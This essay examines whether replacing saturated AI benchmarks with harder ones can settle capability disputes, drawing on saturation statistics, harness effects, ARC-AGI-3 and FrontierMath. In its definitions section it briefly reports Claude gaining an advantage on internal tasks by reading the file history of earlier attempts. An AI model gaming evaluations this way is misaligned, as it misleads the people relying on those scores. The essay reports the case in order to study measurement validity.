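# Whether replacing saturated benchmarks can settle disputed AI capability and safety claims

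## Benchmarks, saturation and the kinds of claim in dispute

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The tasks may be exam questions, visual puzzles, software bugs to fix or customer refunds to process. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, researchers use them to track progress, and governments have begun to rely on them in regulation. As models improve, the best models' scores tend to cluster near the top of the scale, which is called saturation. Someone then builds a replacement, usually a harder one, and scores begin to rise again. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, took longer than most to saturate, but *rip classic benchmarks*, a commentary from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now describes it as "clearly saturated", along with many other classic tests in science, mathematics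 and coding.

A harder test spreads the scores out again. People also hope it will settle disputes about what AI systems can do and how safe they are. Whether it does depends a good deal on what the dispute is about.

### How a score comes about

GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question selection from GPQA, is among the simplest benchmarks. Each question has four possible answers. The tester sends the model the question with instructions on how to reply, uses a small text-matching program to extract the chosen letter, and checks it against the key. The score is the share of correct answers. Yet testers run even this benchmark differently. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* compares four public code libraries that run it and finds four different prompts, along with different settings for how much randomness goes into the model's answers. When Epoch AI varied both for one open model, gpt-oss, the average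 score ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance on a test this short.

Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, gives the standard vocabulary. A task is one problem with defined inputs and a criterion for success, and each attempt at it is a trial. A grader is the logic that scores the attempt, and it may be a program, another AI model or a person. If an agent reports that it has booked a flight, the grader should check whether the reservation exists in the database.

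The harness, or scaffold, is the software around a model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and limits its time or cost. A benchmark score reflects the model and the harness together. Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness shifted results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model. Infrastructure errors can also lower scores. Anthropic found that such errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability, caused as many as 6% of the tasks in one agent benchmark to fail on its machines.

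Scores also depend on how repeated trials are combined, since a model that solves a task once may fail it the next time. An agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts could be reported as scoring about 98% if one success in three tries is enough, or about 42% if all three must succeed.

There are still good reasons to cite benchmark scores in an argument. A benchmark gives every system the same tasks and produces a number, and a sceptic with access to the model can run it again. It also costs less than a field trial or a panel of experts. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST, recommends such tests particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but concedes that they cannot serve every purpose. The stakes can be high. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a set of conference slides by Akhtar and Reuel (2026), cites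 Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, which deals with classifying models as a systemic risk, as a case where benchmarks drive decisions.

### Four kinds of claim

People usually disagree about a claim that a benchmark score is supposed to support, rather than about the score itself. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, in *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), therefore ask evaluators to begin by stating the claim explicitly and deciding whether it concerns a criterion (roughly, a directly observable outcome) or a construct (an abstract trait such as reasoning ability). Official guidance has moved in the same direction. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from a network of ten members including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, treats evaluations as a way to gather evidence for or against claims, and tells evaluators to decide on their purpose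 before they run anything. Disputes about AI mostly involve four kinds of claim.

A ranking claim holds that one system is better than another at something, for example that GPT-5 is a better programmer than Kimi K2 Thinking. Supporting it requires testing both systems on the same tasks under comparable conditions and finding a gap too large to be luck. The tasks need not be especially lifelike, as long as they favour the better programmer. But the harness effects described above are large enough to produce or reverse a ranking without any difference between the models.

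An ability claim is a claim that a system can do a given kind of task. For example, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for the independent evaluation organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) claim that public models now succeed half the time at work that takes a skilled person up to 27 hours, based on new, largely software tasks with checkable answers. Such a claim requires no comparison with another model. It depends on whether the tasks resemble the work in question, and whether the model succeeded by doing that work rather than by taking a shortcut.

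A developer might argue that a release is safe because the model cannot break into a company's network without expert help. Inability claims like this are harder to support than claims of ability, because a model can fail for many reasons besides a lack of ability. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. A researcher then found that the grader was rejecting "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that nobody could reproduce exactly. After repairs and a move to a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%, so the first result had badly understated what it could do.

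A behaviour claim concerns what a system tends to do in use, for instance that an assistant does not deceive its users. A model that can answer honestly may still answer dishonestly, so evidence of capability is of little help in testing such a claim. Evaluators have to observe the model across many situations like those it will encounter in practice. NAAIMES calls such tests propensity evaluations and leaves them outside its guidance, which deals largely with capability.

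If a model scores 90% on a sound test of finding security holes in software, that is good evidence that it can find such holes, and it refutes any claim that it cannot. The score shows that the model is better than a rival only if the rival took the same test under similar conditions and did clearly worse. The score is not evidence of whether the model would attack a system if a user asked it to.

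Four more terms help explain why a score may not support a claim. Contamination is a system's exposure to test questions or answers, in training or during the test itself. Anthropic caught Claude gaining an advantage on some internal tasks by reading the stored file history of earlier attempts. Gaming means raising a score without improving the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. On some multiple-choice tests, for example, a model can learn to pick the right option without reading the question. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability or trait it is said to measure. A test of medical knowledge might have high construct validity for that purpose but very little as a measure of skill with patients. Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a model's best performance through better prompts, better tools or more attempts. Too little elicitation leads a test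 to understate the model's ability, which is a particular worry for inability claims.

### What saturation is

People use "saturated" loosely, sometimes for a score near 100% and sometimes for a score that matches human performance. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to define it. This is the full paper behind the slides, and it appeared in February 2026 and then at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. It calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically alike and are approaching the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. The definition doesn't depend on human performance, so a benchmark can still rank models that have passed the human level if their scores differ measurably.

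The paper calls it stagnation when the top models are tied far below the ceiling. The models may all have hit the same obstacle, or the test may contain faulty tasks, which partly caused a plateau on SWE-bench Verified. Stagnation can end. Akhtar and Reuel cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles on which models had similar scores until a technical breakthrough separated them.

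Applying the definition requires deciding statistically when two scores are "alike". NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions from which they might have come. A claim that a model is good at science is about generalized accuracy. For that claim, the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond are a sample, so the score has a margin of error like that of an opinion poll, even though every model answers the same questions. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

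Akhtar and colleagues build their measure on that margin of error. Write *s* for a model's score as a fraction and *m* for the effective number of tasks. The standard error of the score, its typical chance variation, is about

SE(*s*) = √( *s*(1 − *s*) / *m* )

They take the five best models and look at the gap between the first, *s*₁, and the fifth, *s*₅. The standard error of the gap combines those of the two scores:

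SE(gap) = √( *s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/*m* + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)/*m* )

Dividing the gap by its standard error gives the normalised range, a ratio of signal to noise:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE(gap)

The saturation index then turns this into a number between 0 and 1:

*S* = exp(−*R*²)

If the top five have the same score, *R* is 0 and *S* is 1. As their scores spread out, *S* falls towards 0. The paper sorts the results into five bins: very low (under 0.01), low (under 0.3), moderate (under 0.7), high (under 0.9) and very high. Separately, it treats two models as indistinguishable at the usual 95% confidence level when *R* is no more than 1.96.

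The result depends on *m*, which would ordinarily be *n*, the actual number of tasks. The paper instead uses the square root of *n* by default, because its benchmarks range from a few dozen tasks to several hundred thousand. With the ordinary formula, the largest benchmarks would have almost no margin of error and so would hardly ever count as saturated.

### A worked example

On an invented benchmark of 500 tasks, the best model scores 81% and the fifth-best 78%. The two variance terms are 0.81 × 0.19 = 0.154 and 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.172, which sum to about 0.326. Dividing the sum by the square root of 500, about 22.4, and taking the square root of the result gives a standard error of 0.121, or 12.1 percentage points. The three-point gap is about a quarter of that, so *R* is 0.25 and *S* is 0.94, which makes the benchmark very highly saturated.

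Counting all 500 tasks reduces the standard error to 2.6 points, raises *R* to 1.18 and lowers *S* to 0.25, which moves the same leaderboard into the low bin.

The table compares this with two real benchmarks from the paper, MATH-500 (competition mathematics problems) and Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 very hard questions from many disciplines). The rows that count every task use the same formulas with *n* in place of its square root.

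| Benchmark | Gap, first to fifth | Effective tasks | Standard error of gap | *R* | *S* | Bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 3.0 points | 22 (default) | 12.1 points | 0.25 | 0.94 | Very high |
| Invented example | 3.0 points | 500 (all) | 2.6 points | 1.18 | 0.25 | Low |
| MATH-500 | 1.0 point | 22 (default) | 3.4 points | 0.30 | 0.92 | Very high |
| MATH-500 | 1.0 point | 500 (all) | 0.7 points | 1.40 | 0.14 | Low |
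| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.4 points | 50 (default) | 9.3 points | 1.23 | 0.22 | Low |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.4 points | 2,500 (all) | 1.3 points | 8.70 | Near 0 | Very low |

In the invented example, the 3-point gap is within the 95% noise on either count, since it would have to exceed about 24 points on the default setting or 5 points with all tasks counted. Neither count justifies announcing a winner, but the index's label moves from one end of the scale nearly to the other. The top five models on MATH-500 scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. Most people would call that saturated, but the index puts the benchmark in the low bin when every task is counted.

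Humanity's Last Exam has the opposite problem. The paper says that it "retains strong discriminative power", but on the default setting its *R* of 1.23 is below 1.96, so its first and fifth models are tied under the paper's own 95% rule. The difference between them is clear only when all the questions are counted.

One reason for a generous margin of error is that leaderboards often mix results from different testers and harnesses. The choice of harness can change a score by more than ten per cent, and the ordinary formula doesn't account for this. But the formula treats the two models as if they had answered different questions. Since they answered the same ones, comparing their results question by question would usually give a smaller error. The square root is a compromise that keeps very large tests from dominating the others, and it isn't based on measurements of how much leaderboard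 scores vary.

A second difficulty, independent of *m*, is that the index measures only one of the two conditions in the definition of saturation. It uses the top model's score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the leader counts as being at the ceiling whatever it scored. LiveBench, a benchmark whose makers refresh its questions regularly, gets an index of 0.99, among the highest possible, although its leading models score around 79%. The paper attributes this to stagnation. A high *S* therefore means that the leading models are tied, and one still has to check their scores to see whether the benchmark leaves them room to improve.

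### What the study found

Akhtar and colleagues began with the 190 benchmarks used in 61 model reports that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only tests with clear protocols and usable leaderboards, generally ones that had appeared in at least five reports, then added others to fill gaps, ending with 60. A team of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, such as its age, its size, who wrote the questions and whether the answers were public. A second person reviewed every entry.

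Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 showed high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. Other writers have cited this result as "nearly half", but it needs the caveat from the worked example. In a rerun that counted all tasks, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18%) stayed in the same bin. Counting more tasks can only lower the index, so the number of highly saturated benchmarks could only have fallen. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two analyses. The study is therefore a decent guide to which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but its count of saturated benchmarks is shaky.

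Item-level evidence still suggests that the problem is widespread. *MMGist* (2026) ran 12 models on 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks that combine text with images, a type that Akhtar and colleagues had excluded. The models' average accuracy was above 90% on 49.7% of the items. About half the questions therefore do very little to separate current models, though this does not show that the leaders are tied. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) also works item by item, and counts a question as saturated once the three strongest reference models of a half-year period all answer it correctly at the first attempt. An item-level definition lets testers set aside the saturated questions and keep the rest.

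In a regression that considered the recorded properties together, age and test-set size were the steadiest predictors of saturation, with older benchmarks more saturated and larger ones less. The age result is weaker than it sounds. Among benchmarks under two years old, 42.9% were saturated, against 54.5% of those over five years old, and the age trend taken alone was not statistically significant. The paper suggests that developers keep optimising against a fixed target until the differences between models disappear, but it does not claim to have shown this. Older tests were also written with weaker models in mind. The size result is partly a product of how the index is calculated, because a larger test has a smaller standard error and hence a lower *S* for the same gap. The result is still useful, since a larger test can resolve smaller differences.

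Many benchmark makers keep their questions or answers private so that models cannot train on them. The study's most noticed finding was that this showed no sign of delaying saturation. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to justify describing the hypothesis that privacy delays saturation as rejected. A private benchmark may also give more trustworthy scores than a public one, even when its top models are tied.

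Expert-written benchmarks seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones of comparable age. The crowdsourced tests were older on average, which complicates the comparison, and the paper describes this advice as tentative. Open-ended questions fared no better than multiple choice. Multilingual tests looked more durable than English-only ones until the analysis accounted for age, since the multilingual tests averaged 33 months old and the English-only tests 49.

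All of this is now out of date. The sample leaderboard for GPQA-Diamond lists models of the GPT-5 generation at between 82.9% and 87.7%, and according to Epoch AI the test has since saturated. The records also contain errors. The same table lists 564 questions for GPQA-Diamond, while Epoch AI counts 198, though either figure would put it in the high bin.

### When saturation is good news

According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, a saturated benchmark can still separate strong models from weak ones but is unreliable for ranking the strongest models. Near-perfect scores may nevertheless support a claim about ability. If the test is valid and the best models get nearly everything right, the simplest explanation is that they have mastered the task. Akhtar and colleagues make this point and regard saturation as neutral in itself.

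Software teams even make use of saturation. Anthropic recommends that a test of what an agent can do start with a low pass rate and "graduate" into a regression suite once the agent passes nearly everything. The team reruns this suite after every change to check that nothing has broken, so a score near 100% is normal and a drop is the useful signal. Such a suite cannot measure further progress. Qodo, a company that makes code-review tools, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its tests gave the model a single attempt at short problems. The model had improved on longer and more complex problems, and Qodo had to build a new test to see the improvement.

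Whether high scores amount to mastery depends on the benchmark's validity, which the formula for *S* does not include. Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 40 had documented quality problems, including wrong answers in the key, ambiguous questions and overlap with training data. Akhtar and Reuel regard saturation on a test with known validity problems as the worst case, because it makes people falsely confident that a capability question has been resolved.

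## The case that harder benchmarks can settle disputes

People who build replacement benchmarks usually accept that the old ones had faults. They argue that a harder, better-made test can still make both sides commit in advance to what a result would mean, which debate alone can't do. The claim that language models cannot cope with anything new is too vague to check. But if someone claims that no model will solve a particular set of unpublished puzzles that untrained people can solve, one model solving them would disprove the claim.

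The most obvious benefit of a harder test is that it separates systems whose scores have converged on an older one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch announcement for that model, reports scores between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA-Diamond for five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. On Terminal-Bench Science, a newer test, the same five range from 21.4% to 64.6%. Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, are 1.1 points apart on the old test and 31.2 points apart on the new one.

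Under its testing policy, ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, releases a new version of them roughly once a year, partly because private questions may gradually leak. Each release "shifts the frontier signal onto fresh tasks".

Supporters can also point to questions that a new test has answered. In May 2026 Epoch AI wrote that the evidence on whether models get better at a game by playing it repeatedly was negative but patchy, and that benchmarking could improve that evidence. Epoch AI now has such a benchmark, based on the board game Earthborne Rangers. Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, similarly thinks that Fable 5.2's gain on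 the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, is enough to establish that it can handle tasks that were previously impossible.

### Epoch AI's recipe

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) gives the most explicit advice on what the new tests should look like. Classic reasoning benchmarks used text-only tasks that were easy to grade and that human experts could do in a few hours, and better than the models could. Epoch AI thinks this combination is obsolete and advises benchmark makers to drop at least one of these features.

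The easiest way to make a benchmark harder is to use tasks that don't rely on text alone. At a staff gathering, Epoch AI's team laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then gave models the manual and asked in which step each part first appeared. The best models scored around 40%. People seemed able to do the task in well under half an hour, although the team tested this only lightly.

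Longer tasks may also leave room for scores to rise, but some of that room is disappearing quickly. On GraphWalks, which tests whether a model can keep track of a lot of information at once, Claude Mythos scored 80%, while earlier models scored under 40%. Epoch AI is more hopeful about long runs of strategy games and very large software projects, such as writing a C compiler as efficient as those in common use.

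Epoch AI suggests that benchmarks for work that is hard to grade use the judges that professions already have. The official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions by the same criteria they used for contestants. Researchers could likewise submit a model's work to a law review or a short-story competition.

The last option is to set tasks beyond human experts, such as unsolved mathematical problems and optimisation problems in which a system can keep improving after passing the best human result.

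Building benchmarks this way takes more time and money than writing exam questions, and the results may be less useful in an argument. Scores from a panel of judges are easier to dispute than scores from an answer key, because critics can question the judges. If nobody can do the task, there is also no human score for comparison. This approach should produce tests on which models can still improve, but whether the results persuade anyone has to be judged case by case.

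### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam kept most of the format of earlier benchmarks but made the questions much harder. By late 2024 the best models scored around 90% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and it was unclear whether they knew those subjects as specialists do. In January 2025 Long Phan and colleagues introduced the exam, with questions that specialists had written and that leading models of the time had failed. The best score on the full set was 8%. Phan and colleagues said a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself indicate that a model could do research independently or that it was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people at most tasks.

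In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on the exam with tools. The exam can still rank some models. In OpenAI's September table, GPT-6 Astra, which the company introduced as the world's most intelligent model, scored 57.2% with tools, while Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. If all 2,500 questions count, the standard error of that 7.8-point gap is about 1.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it, though differences in the tools might. The three Anthropic models in the table scored within 1.4 points of one another, which is too close for the exam to rank them.

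Critics focused more on the exam's answer key than on the scores. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research non-profit, estimated that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. Errors at that rate make a high score harder to interpret, because a chemist who answered every question correctly would lose marks. The exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in an October 2026 test by the firm Artificial Analysis.

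The narrow claim that models can answer many specialist questions is now well supported. But few people had strongly denied it, and the benchmark's makers had said from the start that high scores would not support broader conclusions. So hardly anyone had to change their mind when scores rose from 8% to 74%.

### ARC-AGI and its sceptics

The ARC-AGI series has had a larger effect on the debate because its makers were sceptics who had said publicly what models could not do. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisation's technical report. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and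 GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Some people took the low scores as evidence of limits to what larger language models could achieve, according to the news site The Decoder.

In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on the ARC-AGI puzzles within ARC Prize's $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% in a version that used 172 times as much computing. The sceptics at ARC Prize conceded a specific argument in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, acknowledging that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model had. They did not accept that o3 was AGI, and predicted that the next version of the puzzles could cut its score to below 30%.

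ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. For each puzzle in it, at least two untrained members of the public had found the solution. The released version of o3, a different model from the preview, scored 3%.

That left two objections to the original result. It had been very expensive, and o3 had trained on the public practice puzzles, which fed a suspicion that labs were tuning their systems to ARC's logic. ARC Prize's annual contest has dealt with the first objection by requiring entrants to run their systems offline on limited hardware. The best 2025 entry scored 24% at 20 cents per puzzle. In 2026, four teams passed 85% on the private puzzles and the winner reached 91.25%, according to the news report *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard in twelve hours,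 using an open model and four modest graphics processors.

The suspicion of tuning is harder to dispel, because the result took a lot of engineering for one contest. Frieder attributes it to many separate choices, including compressing the model and training it further on records of its own attempts. But the winning teams had never seen the private puzzles, so their systems had to work out the puzzles' rules themselves.

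### ARC-AGI-3 and the harness

Before models had saturated the grid puzzles, *ARC Prize 2025* offered a new account of what they lacked, arguing that AI reasoning was still limited by how well a model's knowledge covered the subject. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, therefore puts the model into small turn-based games without instructions. The model has to discover what its moves do, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win.

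Scores depend on both success and efficiency. For each level, the scoring rule divides a human baseline number of moves by the number the model took, and squares the result. A model that takes 100 moves where the baseline is 10 earns (10/100)², or 1%. A model can therefore get a very low score either by failing levels or by completing some of them in far more moves than the baseline.

Every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark launched. Its maker, ARC Prize, saw this as showing how far AI remained from human adaptability, The Decoder reported. In May, ARC Prize analyzed 160 game runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and traced the low scores to flaws in the models' reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

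OpenAI offered another explanation in July. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the private games, although it had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in graph theory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the low score to the official harness. OpenAI's models reason privately before each move, and the harness deleted that reasoning after the move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began dropping the oldest part.

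OpenAI reran the public games, this time keeping the model's reasoning and summarizing the history instead of deleting it. The model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize responded that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

When GPT-6 Astra was released in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses and published both results. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets the model decide which notes to carry forward. The provider adapter uses the developer's own features for preserving reasoning and summarising long histories. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard harness, depending on the reasoning setting. With the adapter, the model scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning turned off,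 and 99.9% at best. This suggests that much of what the standard harness measures is how well a model chooses which notes to keep.

The table shows the same gap for later models. The Fable 5.2 score treated here as an adapter score comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't label harnesses. It probably is one, because the scores listed there for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon are adapter scores.

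| Model | Standard harness | With the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 (public games, OpenAI's tests) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

In March people disagreed about whether an AI system could learn an unfamiliar game about as efficiently as a person. By November that factual question was settled for these games. ARC Prize had produced both of GPT-6.2 Astra's scores itself, so neither side had reason to reject them. The two sides could still disagree about whether the software that manages a model's memory is part of what is being tested.

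ARC Prize and OpenAI both have decent arguments about how to test models on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games through the standard harness, and a common interface shows which model copes best without help. OpenAI replies that its settings are the ones its customers use, and that they do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. The human comparison favours OpenAI here, because the human players could remember their own reasoning between moves. But another run of the benchmark can't settle this, because the disagreement is over what counts as the system.

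The choice of harness changes which model leads. On the standard harness, Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points. With memory features, GPT-6.2 Astra is slightly ahead and all the recent models are close to the ceiling. ARC-AGI-3 is therefore saturated when models have memory features, but it still separates them on the standard harness. Comparing scores across harnesses is misleading. OpenAI's launch table sets GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and only a footnote mentions the change of harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argued that the benchmark supported only the smaller, though still enormous, improvement on the standard harness.

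A harness can also greatly raise an older model's score. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reported 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. Outside developers normally have access only to the public games, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable. Even so, it would be rash to attribute the original scores of under 1% entirely to the models' own limitations.

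ARC Prize substantially revised its view. It had expected AI to keep needing many more moves than people even after AI could finish the games. But on 96% of levels, GPT-6 Astra with the adapter used fewer moves than the median person who completed the level, and ARC Prize acknowledged that the model had surpassed human parity by this measure. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of large language models, also wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model was, by multiple reports, impressive and a genuine advance.

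Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was saying AGI had arrived. ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop answered that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", and the organisation pointed out that it had never promised a perfect score would prove AGI. Its games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most real-world tasks. ARC-AGI-4, which it plans to launch in early 2027, is meant to test whether a system can come up with genuinely new ideas.

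### FrontierMath

When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, models were doing well on school and competition mathematics, but people disagreed about whether they could solve problems like those professional mathematicians work on. Epoch AI offered the benchmark as a measure of progress towards expert-level mathematics. It consisted of original, unpublished problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Models solved fewer than 2% of the problems, and the mathematician Terence Tao expected the hardest ones to remain beyond AI for at least several years.

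The problems lasted less than two years. In OpenAI's September 2026 table, GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest level. Almost all the percentages in that row are consistent with a set of 41 problems, which would mean that Astra missed one. On a set that small, a few problems change the score substantially. The Next Web cites Emily Forlini of *Fortune*, who compared archived copies of OpenAI's post and found that Fable 5.1's score changed after publication from 87.8% to 78%, the equivalent of four problems out of 41.

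The scores are nevertheless high enough that the original question has an answer. In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, which made the test, called the moment the "end of one era, start of another". A determined sceptic could still raise two objections. FrontierMath problems have definite final answers, so a model may sometimes reach the right one without a sound argument. People also already knew the answers, so the sceptic can suspect that some had reached the models, especially since OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to many of its problems.

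### Problems that nobody had solved

FrontierMath: Open Problems is designed to rule out the second reply. Epoch AI collects problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, and selects those for which a computer program can check a proposed solution. Checking a solution can be easy even when finding one is hard. For example, anyone can check the proposed factors of a large number by multiplying them together.

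Unsolved problems make the best case for the view that harder benchmarks settle disputes, because a model can't have memorised an answer that nobody had found. But the problems have to be unsolved in fact. In October 2025 OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, explained that the model had found existing solutions in the literature, and that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Specialists therefore have to search the literature thoroughly before adding a problem to a benchmark.

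A single solved problem can also settle a dispute, whatever the average score means. Suppose a model solves one of 20 open problems. Its 5% score is a poor guide to its general mathematical ability, because the problems aren't a representative sample of mathematics and one success is a tiny count. But the solution disproves the claim that no AI system can solve a problem that has defeated human mathematicians, even if the other 19 problems were badly chosen. The harness matters less too, because a solution's correctness doesn't depend on the software used to run the model.

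Results from outside the benchmark can also settle disputes. For more than a decade, the best theorem about small gaps between prime numbers was that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this to 240, and OpenAI then published a proof, reached with GPT-6 Astra's help, lowering it to 186. Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, has produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about the primes. These results show that AI systems can do more than repeat mathematics that people have already done.

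People were involved in both cases, and an outsider can't easily tell how much they contributed, which again raises the question of what counts as the system. A benchmark of open problems is better in this respect than a collection of announcements, because testers can give every model the same problems, control how much help it gets, and record failures as well as successes.

### What a solved problem does not prove

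A single solution shows that a system succeeded once. Judging its reliability requires knowing how many problems it attempted and how often it was wrong, and announcements of breakthroughs tend to leave out the failures. Repeating the test is difficult because later models may have been trained on the published solution. Failures on open problems are even less informative, because a problem that no model solves may be beyond current AI or may have no solution of the kind requested.

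A program can check only certain kinds of answer, so these problems come only from areas where success is unusually clear. Marcus suspects that models like GPT-6 Astra do best in such areas and will have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. He calls the robustness of Astra's abilities "THE key question". Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly missed one question from GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, but it thinks such lapses are becoming harder to find and probably matter little in practice.

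A model that can solve very hard problems can be much weaker at other tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture when OpenAI reran it on the ARC-AGI-3 public games with its preferred settings. The model scored 38.3%, while OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%. The later GPT-6.2 Astra has a perfect score on the benchmark's private games with the adapter, but Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it solves extremely hard problems yet has great difficulty working out what the user wanted.

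## The case that a harder benchmark leaves the dispute where it was

A critic can accept every recent score on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 and still reject what people conclude from them. The objection rests on construct validity. Suppose a model answers 95% of a set of school word problems correctly, and its developer concludes that it can reason mathematically. The tester has observed only how the model did on those questions. To claim that it can solve school word problems in general, the developer has to assume that the questions are a fair sample. To claim that it can reason, the developer must also assume that the model reached its answers by reasoning, rather than by remembering similar problems or picking up on cues in the wording. The tester can't tell from the score which of these happened, because a model that remembered the answers would do just as well.

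Suppose the test saturates and someone replaces it with olympiad problems, on which the model scores 30%. Anyone who wants to draw a conclusion about reasoning has to make the same assumptions about the new questions as about the old ones, so people who disagreed about what produced the old score can still disagree about the new one.

Unsolved problems rule out memorised answers only because nobody knew the answers. If a model solved an equally hard problem with a published solution, it could still have memorised the answer.

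*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai et al., 2024) distinguishes a loose background idea, an explicit definition of it, the instrument that measures it, and the resulting measurements. The paper argues that AI researchers tend to go from the loose idea to the instrument without defining the idea explicitly. If a benchmark's makers never settled what would count as reasoning, writing harder questions won't define it, and two people may disagree about a score because they mean different things by "reasoning".

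### Four kinds of validity

Psychologists have long faced this problem, because nobody can directly observe a trait such as openness to experience. They have developed several ways to check a test, four of which matter most for AI benchmarks.

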